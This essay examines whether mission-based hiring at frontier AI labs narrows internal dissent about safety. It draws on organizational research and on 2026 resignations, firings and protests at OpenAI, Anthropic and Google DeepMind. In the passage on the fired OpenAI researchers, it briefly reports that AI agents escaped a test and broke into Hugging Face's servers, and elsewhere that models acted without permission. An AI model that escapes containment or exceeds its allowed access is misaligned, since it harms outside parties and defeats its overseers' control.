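French-Owen wrote that growth at this speed broke the company's communication, reporting lines and hiring processes. He also found that teams had very different cultures. Some always worked at full speed, while others spent their days monitoring long training runs. This fits the idea that a company-wide average is a poor guide to what a particular newcomer will learn.

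He was more positive about safety. He thought OpenAI had more people working on it than outsiders assumed, though they focused more on practical problems, such as hate speech, self-harm and help with biological weapons, than on the risk of AI systems seeking power. A lab can protect safety work from rapid growth by making it somebody's job and hiring more people to do it. French-Owen's account doesn't show whether product engineers without that job would delay a launch. He worked on a coding product for some of his time there and liked the fast pace.

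Dario Amodei said in February 2026 that Anthropic had done an "extraordinarily good job, even if not perfect" of holding itself together, and that everyone had faith that their colleagues were there for the right reason. More than half of the people who worked there by the autumn joined after he said this. Nolan later spoke to three former employees and two other people familiar with the company, who said that Anthropic had at times struggled to hold on to its safety-conscious culture as it grew. A spokesperson replied that the company remained true to its vision. The sources' account is consistent with such rapid growth, but all five are anonymous, and a general complaint about culture could refer to anything from skipped tests to a less friendly workplace. It can't show how far the norms have weakened.

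*A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), a signed account, points to a cause other than the newcomers. Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, rose to lead a team that built internal research infrastructure, and resigned in the late summer of 2026. Zarkesh believes that Anthropic does select for altruistic employees and leaders, but that its strategy changed anyway. By this account, the company was at first unsure whether to do any research that makes AI more capable, then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and later came to see pushing the frontier forward as desirable.

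Zarkesh's explanation is that people who think their company is the one most likely to do good have an unselfish reason to keep it ahead, and therefore to compromise on safety. This is one former employee's reading, and Zarkesh left partly because of these doubts. But the mechanism doesn't depend on bad hires. In the dilution example, a lab protects its norm by recruiting more people who care about the mission. If Zarkesh is right, those recruits could be the ones most easily persuaded that the mission now calls for an earlier launch.

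## The argument that mission screening narrows dissent

Zarkesh's account raises an awkward possibility for a lab that hires for mission. The lab could choose sincere people, teach them its norms well, and still become worse at noticing its own mistakes because its staff agree too readily. Critics of this kind of hiring make a more general argument with four premises:

1. Mission screening selects people who share beliefs.
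2. People who share beliefs bring a narrower range of views.
3. A narrower range of views produces fewer objections.
4. Fewer objections lead to worse decisions about safety.

The conclusion follows only if all four premises hold for the same kind of disagreement. An engineer who wants another week of testing before a launch disagrees about how to pursue the mission, while one who thinks the lab shouldn't build frontier AI at all disputes the assumption behind the mission. The same interview could lead a lab to hire more people who would ask for the extra week and fewer who would question whether to build frontier AI.

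### Whether screening selects for shared beliefs

Schneider predicted that attraction, hiring and departures would make the people in an organization more alike. In 1998 he and three colleagues tested this using personality questionnaires from about 13,000 managers at 142 American organizations. Managers at the same organization resembled each other more than chance would explain. In 2005 Tomas Giberson, Christian Resick and Marcus Dickson found similar patterns in personality and some personal values at 32 organizations.

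Part of the resemblance comes from occupation. Robert Satterwhite and colleagues reported in 2009 that people in the same occupation were even more alike than people in the same organization, so a lab full of machine-learning researchers would probably look fairly uniform even without a values interview. These studies also measured broad traits, and people with similar traits can still disagree completely about whether to train a more powerful model.

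Beliefs about the work itself may converge too. Van den Steen argues in *On the Origin of Shared Beliefs (and Corporate Culture)* that when a project depends on correct decisions, people prefer colleagues who share their assumptions, because they expect those colleagues to decide correctly. People who work together then learn from the same experiences and come to agree even more. Both processes can happen without a mission screen, so a lab that adopts one adds to a tendency it would have anyway.

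Interviewers can also select for similarities that have nothing to do with the mission. For *Hiring as Cultural Matching* (2012), Rivera interviewed 120 people who hired for elite banks, law firms and consultancies, and spent nine months in one firm's recruiting department. The firms told interviewers to assess "fit", and more than half of the interviewees considered it the most important criterion at the interview stage, ahead of analytical thinking and communication. They mostly took fit to mean how candidates spent their free time. About four in five used some version of an airport test, asking themselves whether they would enjoy being stranded with the candidate in a snowstorm.

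Rivera also showed them invented résumés, including one for Blake, who listed lacrosse, squash and rowing. A hiring manager at a "scrappy" law firm rejected him because of those sports, while a manager at a more genteel investment bank picked him partly for the lacrosse. At the firm Rivera observed, a manager argued against a candidate who had done well on the business problem but was too keen on avant-garde film.

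Anthropic's interviewers ask about moral dilemmas rather than leisure interests such as squash. Many of Rivera's interviewers also put fit ahead of experience because they thought their firms' work needed few specialized skills, whereas Anthropic tests candidates' technical skills separately. But one attorney told Rivera that you "use yourself to measure" fit because you have nothing else to go on, and an employee judging whether a stranger's ethics suit Anthropic is in a similar position. The Washington Post reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had used the culture interview even for back-office and policy jobs. According to the excerpts in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026), an Anthropic hiring manager texted an unsuccessful candidate that it was "a bit of an 'are you ready for the cult' interview". The manager was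 presumably joking, but seems to have thought the interview tested for belief.

A good objection to this argument is that the screening may not work. Coaching makes sincere and insincere candidates harder to tell apart, and Amodei reportedly doubts that newer employees came for the mission. Landymore (2026) retold that report under a headline much harsher than the concern itself, *Anthropic CEO Says His Employees Are a Bunch of Untrustworthy Rats*. If many recruits don't share the mission, screening can't have made everyone think alike about it.

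But hiring at Rivera's firms suggests that if interviewers can't recognize real concern about AI and favour people like themselves, the lab could end up with a more uniform staff that is no more cautious than before.

### Whether shared beliefs narrow the range of views

In 2020 Carla Zoe Cremer, a researcher who had worked among effective altruists, argued that their movement had blurred the difference between sharing a goal and agreeing on how to reach it. Its organizations preferred "value-aligned" people for jobs and grants. Cremer complained that nobody had defined the term carefully, and that in practice it required more than a wish to do good. People also had to agree on which problems mattered and whom to trust. She also argued that members relied heavily on each other's informal research and deferred to leaders without checking whether the leaders knew better. She thought this was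 dangerous for a movement that was still unsure how to do the most good.

Many of Anthropic's early employees came from this movement, so Cremer's warning is relevant to the company. But it is an insider's observation, and Cremer didn't measure how much members disagreed. Cremer published it on the movement's forum, where other members discussed it at length, which suggests they were somewhat open to criticism.

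The Washington Post spoke to more than a dozen people familiar with Anthropic's ethos and described a set of beliefs that staff treat as obvious. In Slashdot's excerpts, these are that AI that supersedes humans is inevitable, that the United States must limit China's AI development, and that Claude might be conscious. A person can want AI to be safe without accepting any of them. The first matters most here because it answers the main objection to the company's existence. If somebody will build such AI anyway, a careful company may as well do it. But someone who fears AI just as much might think governments can still prevent this, and would then see Anthropic as adding to the danger.

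"Treated as obvious" is the reporters' summary, and individual employees may differ widely in how confident they are in these beliefs. The Information reported that some researchers call the company's staff "cultish", but the word is vague and a rival's employees might be inclined to use it. People can also voice the same beliefs while privately doubting them, as in Ellinas and colleagues' model.

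Vendrov remembers that when the company had about forty people at its San Francisco office, somebody said at lunch that they were all there because they worried about existential risk. Vendrov's teammate replied that some of them just thought the technology was cool. There was an awkward pause, the first speaker nodded, and they changed the subject. The exchange suggests that early staff had different motives but felt some pressure not to discuss them.

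People outside the company who share the founders' fears have reached the opposite conclusion. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed. An interviewer who tested only for concern about AI could pass these researchers, but few of them probably apply, since they would have to help build what they want to stop. Much of the narrowing on this question may therefore happen before Anthropic interviews anyone.

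Factors other than screening can also produce near-unanimity. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees signed the letter supporting Altman in 2023, although the company wasn't known for an unusually demanding values interview. There are no comparable accounts of what Google DeepMind staff regard as obvious, so it is hard to say whether Anthropic is more uniform than its rivals or has just attracted more reporters.

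### Why like-minded colleagues test less

The economist Van den Steen (2010) shows in *Culture Clash* that shared beliefs and values within an organization lead to more delegation, less monitoring, greater effort, faster coordination and more communication. They also lead to less experimentation and less information gathering.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a lab must choose between safeguards A and B, and only one of them works. The right choice earns 100 points and the wrong one earns none. A manager is 80% sure that A is right, but a colleague will make the decision. If the colleague also favours A, the manager expects 80 points. A test that revealed the right answer would raise this to 100, so it is worth 20 points. If the colleague favours B, the manager expects only 20 points without the test, so it is worth 80. If running the test deducts 30 points, she will ask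 for it only when she and the colleague disagree.

She might take the decision back and choose A herself. She would then lose interest in the test, but her colleague, who is just as sure that she has chosen wrongly, would start demanding it. Whoever isn't making the decision has a strong reason to want evidence while the two disagree, but neither has one when they agree.

In the same numerical example, agreement benefits the manager, who loses nothing by delegating to somebody who would choose A and has little reason to watch them. In related work on open disagreement, Van den Steen studies managers who can persuade a colleague or overrule them, in projects that also depend on the colleague's effort. Managers of like-minded teams rarely have to choose between the two.

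If A has an 80% chance of being right, the pair who agree do better on average by skipping the test. They can expect 80 points, while the pair who test get 70. But an outsider who thinks A and B are equally likely to be right would expect the pair who agree to get only 50. Whether they should have tested depends on whether their confidence was justified, which they are badly placed to judge. This fits Van den Steen's earlier conclusion that, from an outsider's perspective, firms on average invest too much in making their staff alike.

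In an economics dissertation, Senkov considers an employer who leans towards one option and needs an expert to investigate. The employer does best with an expert who leans less strongly, because someone less certain will look harder. In the example above, an expert who was 60% sure of A would value the test at 40 points, more than the 30 it requires, and so would run it. Senkov shows that the benefit of better information always outweighs the harm from a small misalignment between employer and expert, and that this holds even if the expert can only recommend a decision. A lab could apply this without hiring opponents, by choosing evaluators who are somewhat less convinced than its leaders that its models are safe.

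In these models, people reason carefully about their interests, but real engineers also run tests for other reasons, including habit and professional pride. A safety norm could make up for some of the missing motive to test. If everyone at a lab believes an AI model is harmless but also believes in finishing every test, they will finish the tests.

### Learning the house view too quickly

James March described a related cost in 1991, using a computer model of how an organization learns. Reality in the model consists of 30 independent facts, each set to either 1 or −1. Each of the organization's 50 members starts with a belief about every fact, which may be right, wrong or blank. The organization also has an official view of each fact, which starts blank.

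In every round, wherever the official view isn't blank, each member who disagrees with it adopts it with a fixed probability, which represents the speed of socialization. The official view then tends to move towards the majority opinion among members whose beliefs are more accurate overall than it is. Learning stops once everyone agrees, even if some of the shared beliefs are false.

March found that slower socialization generally left the organization knowing more in the end. Suppose a newcomer correctly believes that one of the lab's tests misses a dangerous behaviour, and the lab would take six months to discover this. If she has a 50% chance of adopting the official view each month, the chance that she still holds her own view after six months is under 2%, compared with 53% if the monthly chance is 10%.

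Turnover could help too. In March's model, recruits knew less on average than the people they replaced, but their knowledge overlapped less with the official view, so a moderate number of them improved the organization's knowledge. A fast-growing lab gets many new opinions this way, provided its training doesn't lead recruits to abandon them in the first month.

This only seems to contradict Harrison and Carroll's model, in which quick socialization protects a culture as an organization grows, because the two models are about different things. A lab can safely teach a norm such as "report your own errors" as fast as possible, because it isn't trying to discover whether the norm is true. It should be slower to teach newcomers that a particular test catches dangerous models or that nobody could stop the race to build them. That is difficult when the same talks and essays contain both the norms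 and these claims.

The organization in March's model also has an advantage over a real one, because its official view moves towards the views of the members who know more. A lab can sometimes identify those people when the question is whether a test works. But it may not find out for decades who was right about whether to build frontier AI, so preserving disagreement on that question wouldn't guarantee that the lab learned from it.

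### Whether committed people object less

Screening might reduce the number of people who disagree while making those who do more willing to say so. The normative conflict model, which the social psychologist Dominic Packer proposed in 2008, allows for this. In this model, people who identify strongly with a group usually follow its norms, but they dissent when they believe a norm is harming the group. People who identify weakly are more likely to withdraw or go along quietly, because they have less reason to endure an argument for the group's sake.

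In 2009 Packer reported that students who identified strongly with their group were willing to speak about problems that affected it, while those who identified weakly tended to keep quiet. The following year, Packer and Alison Chasteen had students think about how one of their group's norms might do harm. Strongly identified students were more willing to dissent when they thought about harm to the group than when they thought about harm to individuals.

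One point in favor of mission screening is that engineers who joined for the mission have more reason to object to a weak safety test than those who joined for the pay. A careless launch would damage the work they came to do, while an engineer who came for the pay may notice the weak test and decide that objecting would only hurt her.

Students risk very little by sharing an opinion with a researcher, so research on people who report wrongdoing at work is a useful check. In 2005 Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Chockalingam Viswesvaran combined results from 26 samples, with nearly 19,000 people. They found that people who report wrongdoing tend to be competent and fairly senior, which doesn't fit the image of the disgruntled outsider. But personal characteristics were more closely related to whether people said they would report wrongdoing than to whether they did, and a values interview can capture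 only what candidates say they would do.

Interview coaches say that Anthropic's interviewers reward scepticism, including scepticism about Anthropic. If so, the company is at least trying to avoid hiring people who agree with everything. But a coached candidate can prepare a criticism, and will naturally choose one that the interviewer would welcome as thoughtful, such as that Anthropic may be underinvesting in evaluations. Saying that the company should close would raise the question of why the candidate had applied.

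Vendrov's experience suggests that commitment can also lead people to suppress their doubts. He found Anthropic's leaders very responsive to criticism, yet he came to doubt the company's whole approach to alignment. He had a gut feeling that it wasn't doing what mattered, but he couldn't win the arguments, so he concluded that he needed to work harder and find better evidence. In his words, "I swallow my doubts." Someone less impressed by these colleagues might have trusted their own judgement sooner. This is one junior employee's memory of a few months, but it suggests that open argument can silence people who are slower to put their doubts into words.

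Some people even enforce norms they don't believe in. In *Birds of a Feather . . . Enforce Social Norms?*, Li and Van den Steen (2019) model how shared beliefs give rise to such norms, so that an organization's norms can drift away from what its members think. They predict that this is more likely in attractive organizations. A frontier lab, with its valuable shares and brilliant colleagues, is a very attractive employer. An engineer there might frown at a colleague who questions the race with China, while privately wondering about it herself.

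People may also blame screening for silence that has other causes. *Dysmemic Pressure* (McEntire, 2024) collects cases in which staff knew about a problem. Nokia's middle managers knew the company's phone software was failing but sent optimistic reports. Wells Fargo branch employees knew they were opening fraudulent accounts, but they had quotas to meet. McEntire draws on the economist Canice Prendergast, who showed why honest subordinates can turn into yes-men. When a manager rates people by personal judgement, a report that contradicts the manager's beliefs can look like poor work, so staff learn to adjust their reports to fit.

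All of these employees had a different view. McEntire chose famous failures, so these cases don't show how often such incentives silence people elsewhere, but the mechanism doesn't depend on whom a company hires. A lab that hears few objections might therefore get more of them by having its evaluators report to someone other than the manager who wants to launch. That would be easier than changing its recruitment, and it would help even if screening is harmless.

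### Whether more objections make decisions safer

The best evidence that dissent improves thinking comes from Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist who spent decades studying how minority dissent affects the people who hear it. In a 1987 experiment with Julianne Kwan, participants looked at strings of letters that contained a word in capitals, such as NOW. Some were told that most of their group had first noticed the word spelled backwards, WON, and others that only one person had. Everyone then tried to find as many words as possible in new strings. People who had heard about a majority mostly read backwards too. Those who had heard about a lone dissenter read forwards, backwards and in mixed order, and found more words.

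Nemeth concluded that dissenters can help a group even when they are wrong, because the others start to consider more possibilities. An engineer at a lab with a mistaken worry about a model may therefore still lead her colleagues to a real fault. Nemeth and colleagues also found in 2001 that people who sincerely held a minority view stimulated better thinking than people asked to play devil's advocate. A lab whose staff all agree therefore can't fully make up for the lack of sincere dissent by appointing someone to argue the other side.

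In 2006, Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues gave groups of three a more realistic task, choosing the best of several job candidates. Each member had different information, and the right choice became clear only when they pooled it. Groups whose members started with different favourites did better than groups that agreed at the start, even when nobody had initially favoured the right candidate. Their disagreement led them to discuss the information more thoroughly.

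Both tasks had a correct answer, and people lost nothing by taking longer. The benefits of dissent are less reliable in workplaces. Carsten De Dreu and Michael West found in 2001 that teams with more minority dissent were more innovative only when their members took a real part in decisions. If a manager listens politely to an objection and then ignores it, raising it may only tire the person who objected.

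A more serious problem is that the argument doesn't distinguish dissent that favors caution from dissent that opposes it. In a lab that hires on skill alone, the loudest dissent might come from engineers who think the safety tests are a waste of time. Such a lab could have more internal disagreement than a screened one and still launch earlier. Nemeth could reply that these engineers also make their colleagues think, perhaps about which tests are worth running. But if the engineers get their way, the lab will be less cautious despite having more dissent.

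### Two labs and two decisions

Two hypothetical labs each employ 100 equally skilled people. One hires on skill alone, so its staff have the same mix of opinions as its applicants. Of these staff, 30 fear advanced AI and think a careful lab should build it, 10 fear it and think nobody should, and 60 aren't especially worried. The other lab screens for mission. Its interviewers prefer people who both fear AI and agree with the lab's strategy, so 78 of its staff are in the first group, 2 in the second and 20 in the third.

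Each lab must decide whether to release a model before testing is finished and whether to keep building frontier AI at all. Suppose everyone who is worried about AI opposes the early release, everyone who isn't worried would oppose a delay, and half of the people who disagree with any decision say so. The last column shows what would happen if the screened lab tested candidates only for concern about AI, not for agreement with its strategy.

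| | Hires on skill alone | Screens for concern and agreement with its strategy | Screens for concern only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear AI, think a careful lab should build it | 30 | 78 | 60 |
| Fear AI, think nobody should build it | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Not especially worried | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Speak against an early release | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Speak against a delay | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Speak against building frontier AI at all | 5 | 1 | 10 |

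With these invented numbers, screening for agreement doubles the objections to an early release and nearly eliminates objections to the whole project. Screening for concern alone doubles both kinds of objection. So the effect on dissent depends on which beliefs the interviewers reward, and a lab could change that effect while keeping its values interview.

Packer's theory may explain why screened employees would object to an early release but not to the decision to keep building. In the theory, committed members dissent only if they believe the group is harming itself. Screened employees agree that models need proper testing, so they can recognize an early release as harmful. They also believe the world is better off with their lab in the race. While they believe this, continuing to build doesn't look harmful to them, and their commitment gives them a reason to defend the project.

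The assumption that half of the dissenters always speak probably overstates how likely someone who wants to stop building frontier AI is to speak up. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people gave in to a unanimous group's wrong answers about a third of the time, but far less often when one other person gave the right answer. The two people at the screened lab who think nobody should build frontier AI may never learn about each other, in which case neither has an ally. The 80 people who oppose an early release would easily find allies.

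It isn't obvious that a lab should want more staff who reject its purpose. A hospital doesn't need surgeons who oppose surgery, and a team that debated every week whether it should exist would get very little testing done. People outside the labs constantly argue against building frontier AI, and some employees have resigned to make the same argument. Leaders and directors also decide the lab's overall strategy, so even ten objections from engineers might not change it.

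But a lab's staff see some of the evidence before its critics do. If tests began to show that new models were much harder to control than anyone had expected, staff would know months earlier. Those who regard such AI as inevitable might respond by working harder on control, while someone who doubted the project might ask whether to continue. In a 2022 memo quoted by the Post, Amodei put the chance that AI would destroy or permanently stunt humanity, on its current path, at 20% to 30%. At those odds, a mistake about whether to build could matter more than many well-run releases. The summary of *Anthropic Is at War With Itself* (Wong, 2026) describes a company that warns loudly about AI but "can't quite bring itself to slow down".

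A lab could make this question easier to raise by agreeing in advance on the conditions under which it would stop building. An engineer who said those conditions had been met would be asking the lab to keep its word. That is dissent about means, even though the lab might have to stop as a result, and she wouldn't have to persuade 98 colleagues that their careers were a mistake. Anthropic gave up its clearest commitment of this kind when it dropped its pause pledge. Before the company's shares began trading in November 2026, Amodei promised that it would pace its work, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe and under human control. Employees can quote that promise too, but they would first have to agree on how much confidence is enough.

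## What lab staff have done when they disagreed

An employee who thinks her lab has broken a promise can argue, resign or keep quiet. The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), called leaving an organization "exit" and trying to change it "voice". He used "loyalty" to mean an attachment that makes people put off leaving and so gives them a reason to speak up. He thought leaders listen most when they know people could leave but haven't yet.

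Hirschman also warned that when people can easily leave, fewer may stay and push for change. He argued that Nigeria's railways stayed bad partly because the customers who would have complained loudest had switched to lorries. Engineers at frontier labs can change employers about as easily as those customers could switch to lorries.

The table sorts the main public episodes by how staff acted and whether they disputed the lab's methods or its premise. Most people who resigned also criticized their lab in public.

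| Episode | How staff acted | What they disputed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff demand Sam Altman's return, 2023 | Voice, with a threat of exit | Means |
| Safety researchers leave OpenAI, 2024 | Exit | Mostly means |
| Mrinank Sharma leaves Anthropic, February 2026 | Exit | Unclear |
| OpenAI and DeepMind staff back Anthropic in court, March 2026 | Voice | Means |
| Staff of several labs ask for ways to slow AI, July 2026 | Voice | Means |
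| Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic, September 2026 | Exit | Premise |
| David Robinson leaves OpenAI, October 2026 | Exit | Means |
| DeepMind staff oppose military work, 2024 to 2026 | Voice, then exit for some | Means |

The only clear objection to the premise came from someone who was leaving his lab. We'd expect this if people who reject a lab's purpose either never join or don't stay to argue, but one case isn't enough to show that they do.

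### OpenAI

The OpenAI employees who demanded Altman's return in November 2023 could credibly threaten to quit because Microsoft had offered to hire them. The board reinstated him within days. The employees objected to how the board was running the company, not to building AGI. Their success made later objections harder because it removed most of the directors who had been willing to overrule Altman. Tech Brew, summarizing a New Yorker investigation, reports that Altman's allies now fill the board and that an inquiry into the allegations against him never produced a written report.

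Safety researchers had much less leverage. Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had come second to "shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024: *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). In 2023 OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power to the team he helped lead, but the New Yorker found that the team got only 1% or 2%, according to Tech Brew. Leike moved to Anthropic, a competitor.

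Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI the same spring, estimated that departures had cut the number of people working on AGI safety from about 30 to 16. He told Fortune (2024) that he couldn't speak for everyone who had left, but he described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI. He also thought the communications and lobbying teams had gained influence over what researchers could publish.

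These departures led to one concrete change. OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise not to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, even though he estimated that the shares were about 85% of his family's wealth. After the news site Vox published the terms in May 2024, OpenAI dropped them and he kept his shares. He didn't know he would keep them when he refused, so his refusal is much better evidence of conviction than anything he could have said in a job interview.

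In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies to give up such agreements and let staff raise concerns anonymously with directors, regulators and outside experts. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

According to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), David Robinson helped draft OpenAI's preparedness framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier models. In an October 2026 essay for The Atlantic, he objected to OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge. He wanted protections more like those in nuclear power and aviation. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Both could be right, since a company that pauses for the risks it sees can still move too fast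 to notice others.

Robinson wrote that after three and a half years he was one of OpenAI's longest-serving employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). When he resigned, OpenAI lost a critic who was also one of its few veterans, but it isn't clear that anything else changed.

Two days before his essay appeared, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The dispute goes back to July, when OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Korbak wrote that OpenAI said it had fired him for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety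 researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information and denied firing them for speaking out.

The three employees OpenAI fired had posted regularly about AI safety in the preceding weeks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). The posts make retaliation possible, but they don't show that the three followed the rules. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said they feared that the company's statements about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. They could be right even if OpenAI had good grounds to fire them. Most of their colleagues can't see the evidence, and a new hire who has to speak to an outside evaluator may decide to say less.

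### Anthropic

Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's safeguards research team until February 2026. In a much-quoted line of his resignation letter, he wrote about how hard it is to let values govern actions, and he may have meant the company, himself or both. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* points out that he didn't give a specific reason for leaving. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four senior departures from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in about a week. Zoë Hitzig, for example, left OpenAI over its advertising plans, which had little to do with Sharma's worries about a world "in peril".

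Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months. He had worked on making models more capable, at OpenAI from 2023 and at Anthropic from May 2026. Huxiu's *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026), which draws on interviews in New York magazine, reports that the job at first felt to him like any other mathematical research, and that he could leave the philosophy and strategy to other people. By the end, it reports, he was frightened of the models the company was about to train.

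Coxon compared his two employers in the post announcing his departure. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, quotes him as saying that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful. Coxon had spent only four months at Anthropic, but if he is right, the company has succeeded in hiring people who worry about AI, and their worry hasn't slowed it down.

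Coxon objected to more than how either lab tests its models. As Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought the labs' safety work was too weak for the pressure it was under, though he didn't call it fake. He also thought private companies shouldn't decide on their own to build such systems, and he left the industry altogether.

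Two senior colleagues publicly agreed with much of this and stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Anthropic seems to tolerate a good deal of frankness compared with OpenAI, whose then-current employees withheld their names from a much milder letter in 2024. But neither Hubinger nor Marks asked the company to stop. Packer's theory that committed members dissent when they think their group is harming itself doesn't fully explain their position, because they seem to think both that the danger is severe and that working at Anthropic is still worthwhile.

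Coxon's post had effects outside the company. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk. Fortune (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders responded by promising a bill to pause AI development. Within days, Dario Amodei published a plan for more careful development. At the end of the month, AI executives signed a non-binding safety pledge with President Trump, according to *Співробітник служби безпеки OpenAI звільняється, стверджуючи, що культура компанії «порушена»* (Сизов, 2026). It is harder to say how much of this Coxon caused, because Amodei had already signed a statement in July asking for ways to slow down.

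In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. They didn't ask any lab to slow down on its own. OpenAI's chief scientist and several of Anthropic's founders also signed, so an engineer could sign without much fear of upsetting her employer.

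There is no well-documented public case in which an internal objection changed a decision at Anthropic. The closest is Nolan's report that OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training, partly in response to growing concern among researchers, while they investigated incidents in which their models had acted without permission. But the incidents gave leaders a strong reason to pause even without that concern. Successful objections may also leave no public trace, since a researcher who persuades her manager to rerun a weak test has little reason to resign or write an open letter.

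Huxiu relays complaints from some former lab employees that leaders listen carefully to objections and promise to change, then do nothing. Employees whose arguments succeeded had less reason to leave, so these complaints may not be representative.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that many former colleagues are terrified of what they are building but feel trapped, because less conscientious people will take their place if they stop, and they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. Benton chose to join METR to assess AI companies from outside. A lab can't easily answer this kind of doubt by improving its internal discussions, because the staff and their leaders already agree about the danger.

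### Military work

Google DeepMind isn't known for screening candidates for commitment to a mission, but its staff have organized persistently against military contracts. In May 2024 nearly 200 of them, about 5% of the staff, signed a letter asking the company to end such work. In February 2025 Google instead revised its AI principles to remove a pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

The dispute grew in 2026 because Anthropic, a competitor, refused to let the US government use its models for domestic surveillance or for autonomous weapons beyond human control. In February the government designated Anthropic a threat to its supply chain and banned it from federal contracts, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, and Anthropic sued. In March, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.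 They signed as individuals and argued that the government was abusing its power and would discourage open debate about the risks of AI.

These employees defended a rival's right to refuse work that their own employers might want. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists a 27 August ruling that the designation was unlawful retaliation. How much the brief helped is unclear, because Anthropic's own lawyers were also arguing the case.

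They had less success at their own companies. OpenAI quickly made its own deal with the Pentagon, which Altman admitted "looked opportunistic and sloppy", and Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior hardware leader, resigned. She expressed "deep respect for Sam and the team", according to Gizmodo, so she evidently objected to the decision more than to the people who made it.

In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner describes campaigning inside Google against a Pentagon deal before resigning. Turner took the case to Dean over lunch, proposed a framework for such contracts, and finally messaged the chief executive. Senior managers insisted that Google wouldn't give in, but by Turner's account the company then quietly signed. *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that on 1 May the government named Google among eight companies with agreements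 on using AI in classified networks. Turner's account is one side of the story, but it follows Hirschman's sequence closely. Turner stayed to argue, found that even a sympathetic senior figure couldn't or wouldn't stop the deal, and left.

A Google director resigned in June, complaining that management had "lost its moral compass" (Collins, 2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*). Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, left DeepMind in October. Biddle (2026) stresses in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she objected to current contracts, not a speculative AI apocalypse. *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (Slashdot, 2026) reports that the BBC spoke to several other DeepMind workers who had recently resigned or were preparing to.

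Some who stayed are seeking legal power through a union. On 12 November, two unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, a British government body, for a ballot on recognition at Google DeepMind. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) reports that about 1,000 staff would be eligible for membership and that the company would have to respect the result. A union official said managers had treated earlier talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google DeepMind replied that it had listened to supporters and opponents of a union and had acted in good faith.

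These employees were willing to build powerful AI for other customers, so all of this dissent was about means. Screening applicants for worry about AI catastrophe wouldn't particularly select for such dissent, because an engineer could easily pass that interview and have no objection to a weapons contract.

### Reporting channels and employee votes

Formal channels are meant to let employees tell a company that a safety test is wrong without giving up their jobs. Anthropic has promised an anonymous route for reporting violations of its safety framework, and in 2024 OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns.

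California's SB 53 requires a notice of rights and bars labs from retaliating against covered employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the authorities or to a manager with power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the person who made a report every month, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter.

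The protection is narrow. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A report that a model can help design a pathogen would probably qualify, but Robinson's complaint about trial and error or an objection to a legal military contract probably wouldn't. The law also gives no special protection to someone who takes her concerns straight to social media. These channels are much more useful to an engineer who has found a breach or a danger than to one who thinks the strategy is mistaken.

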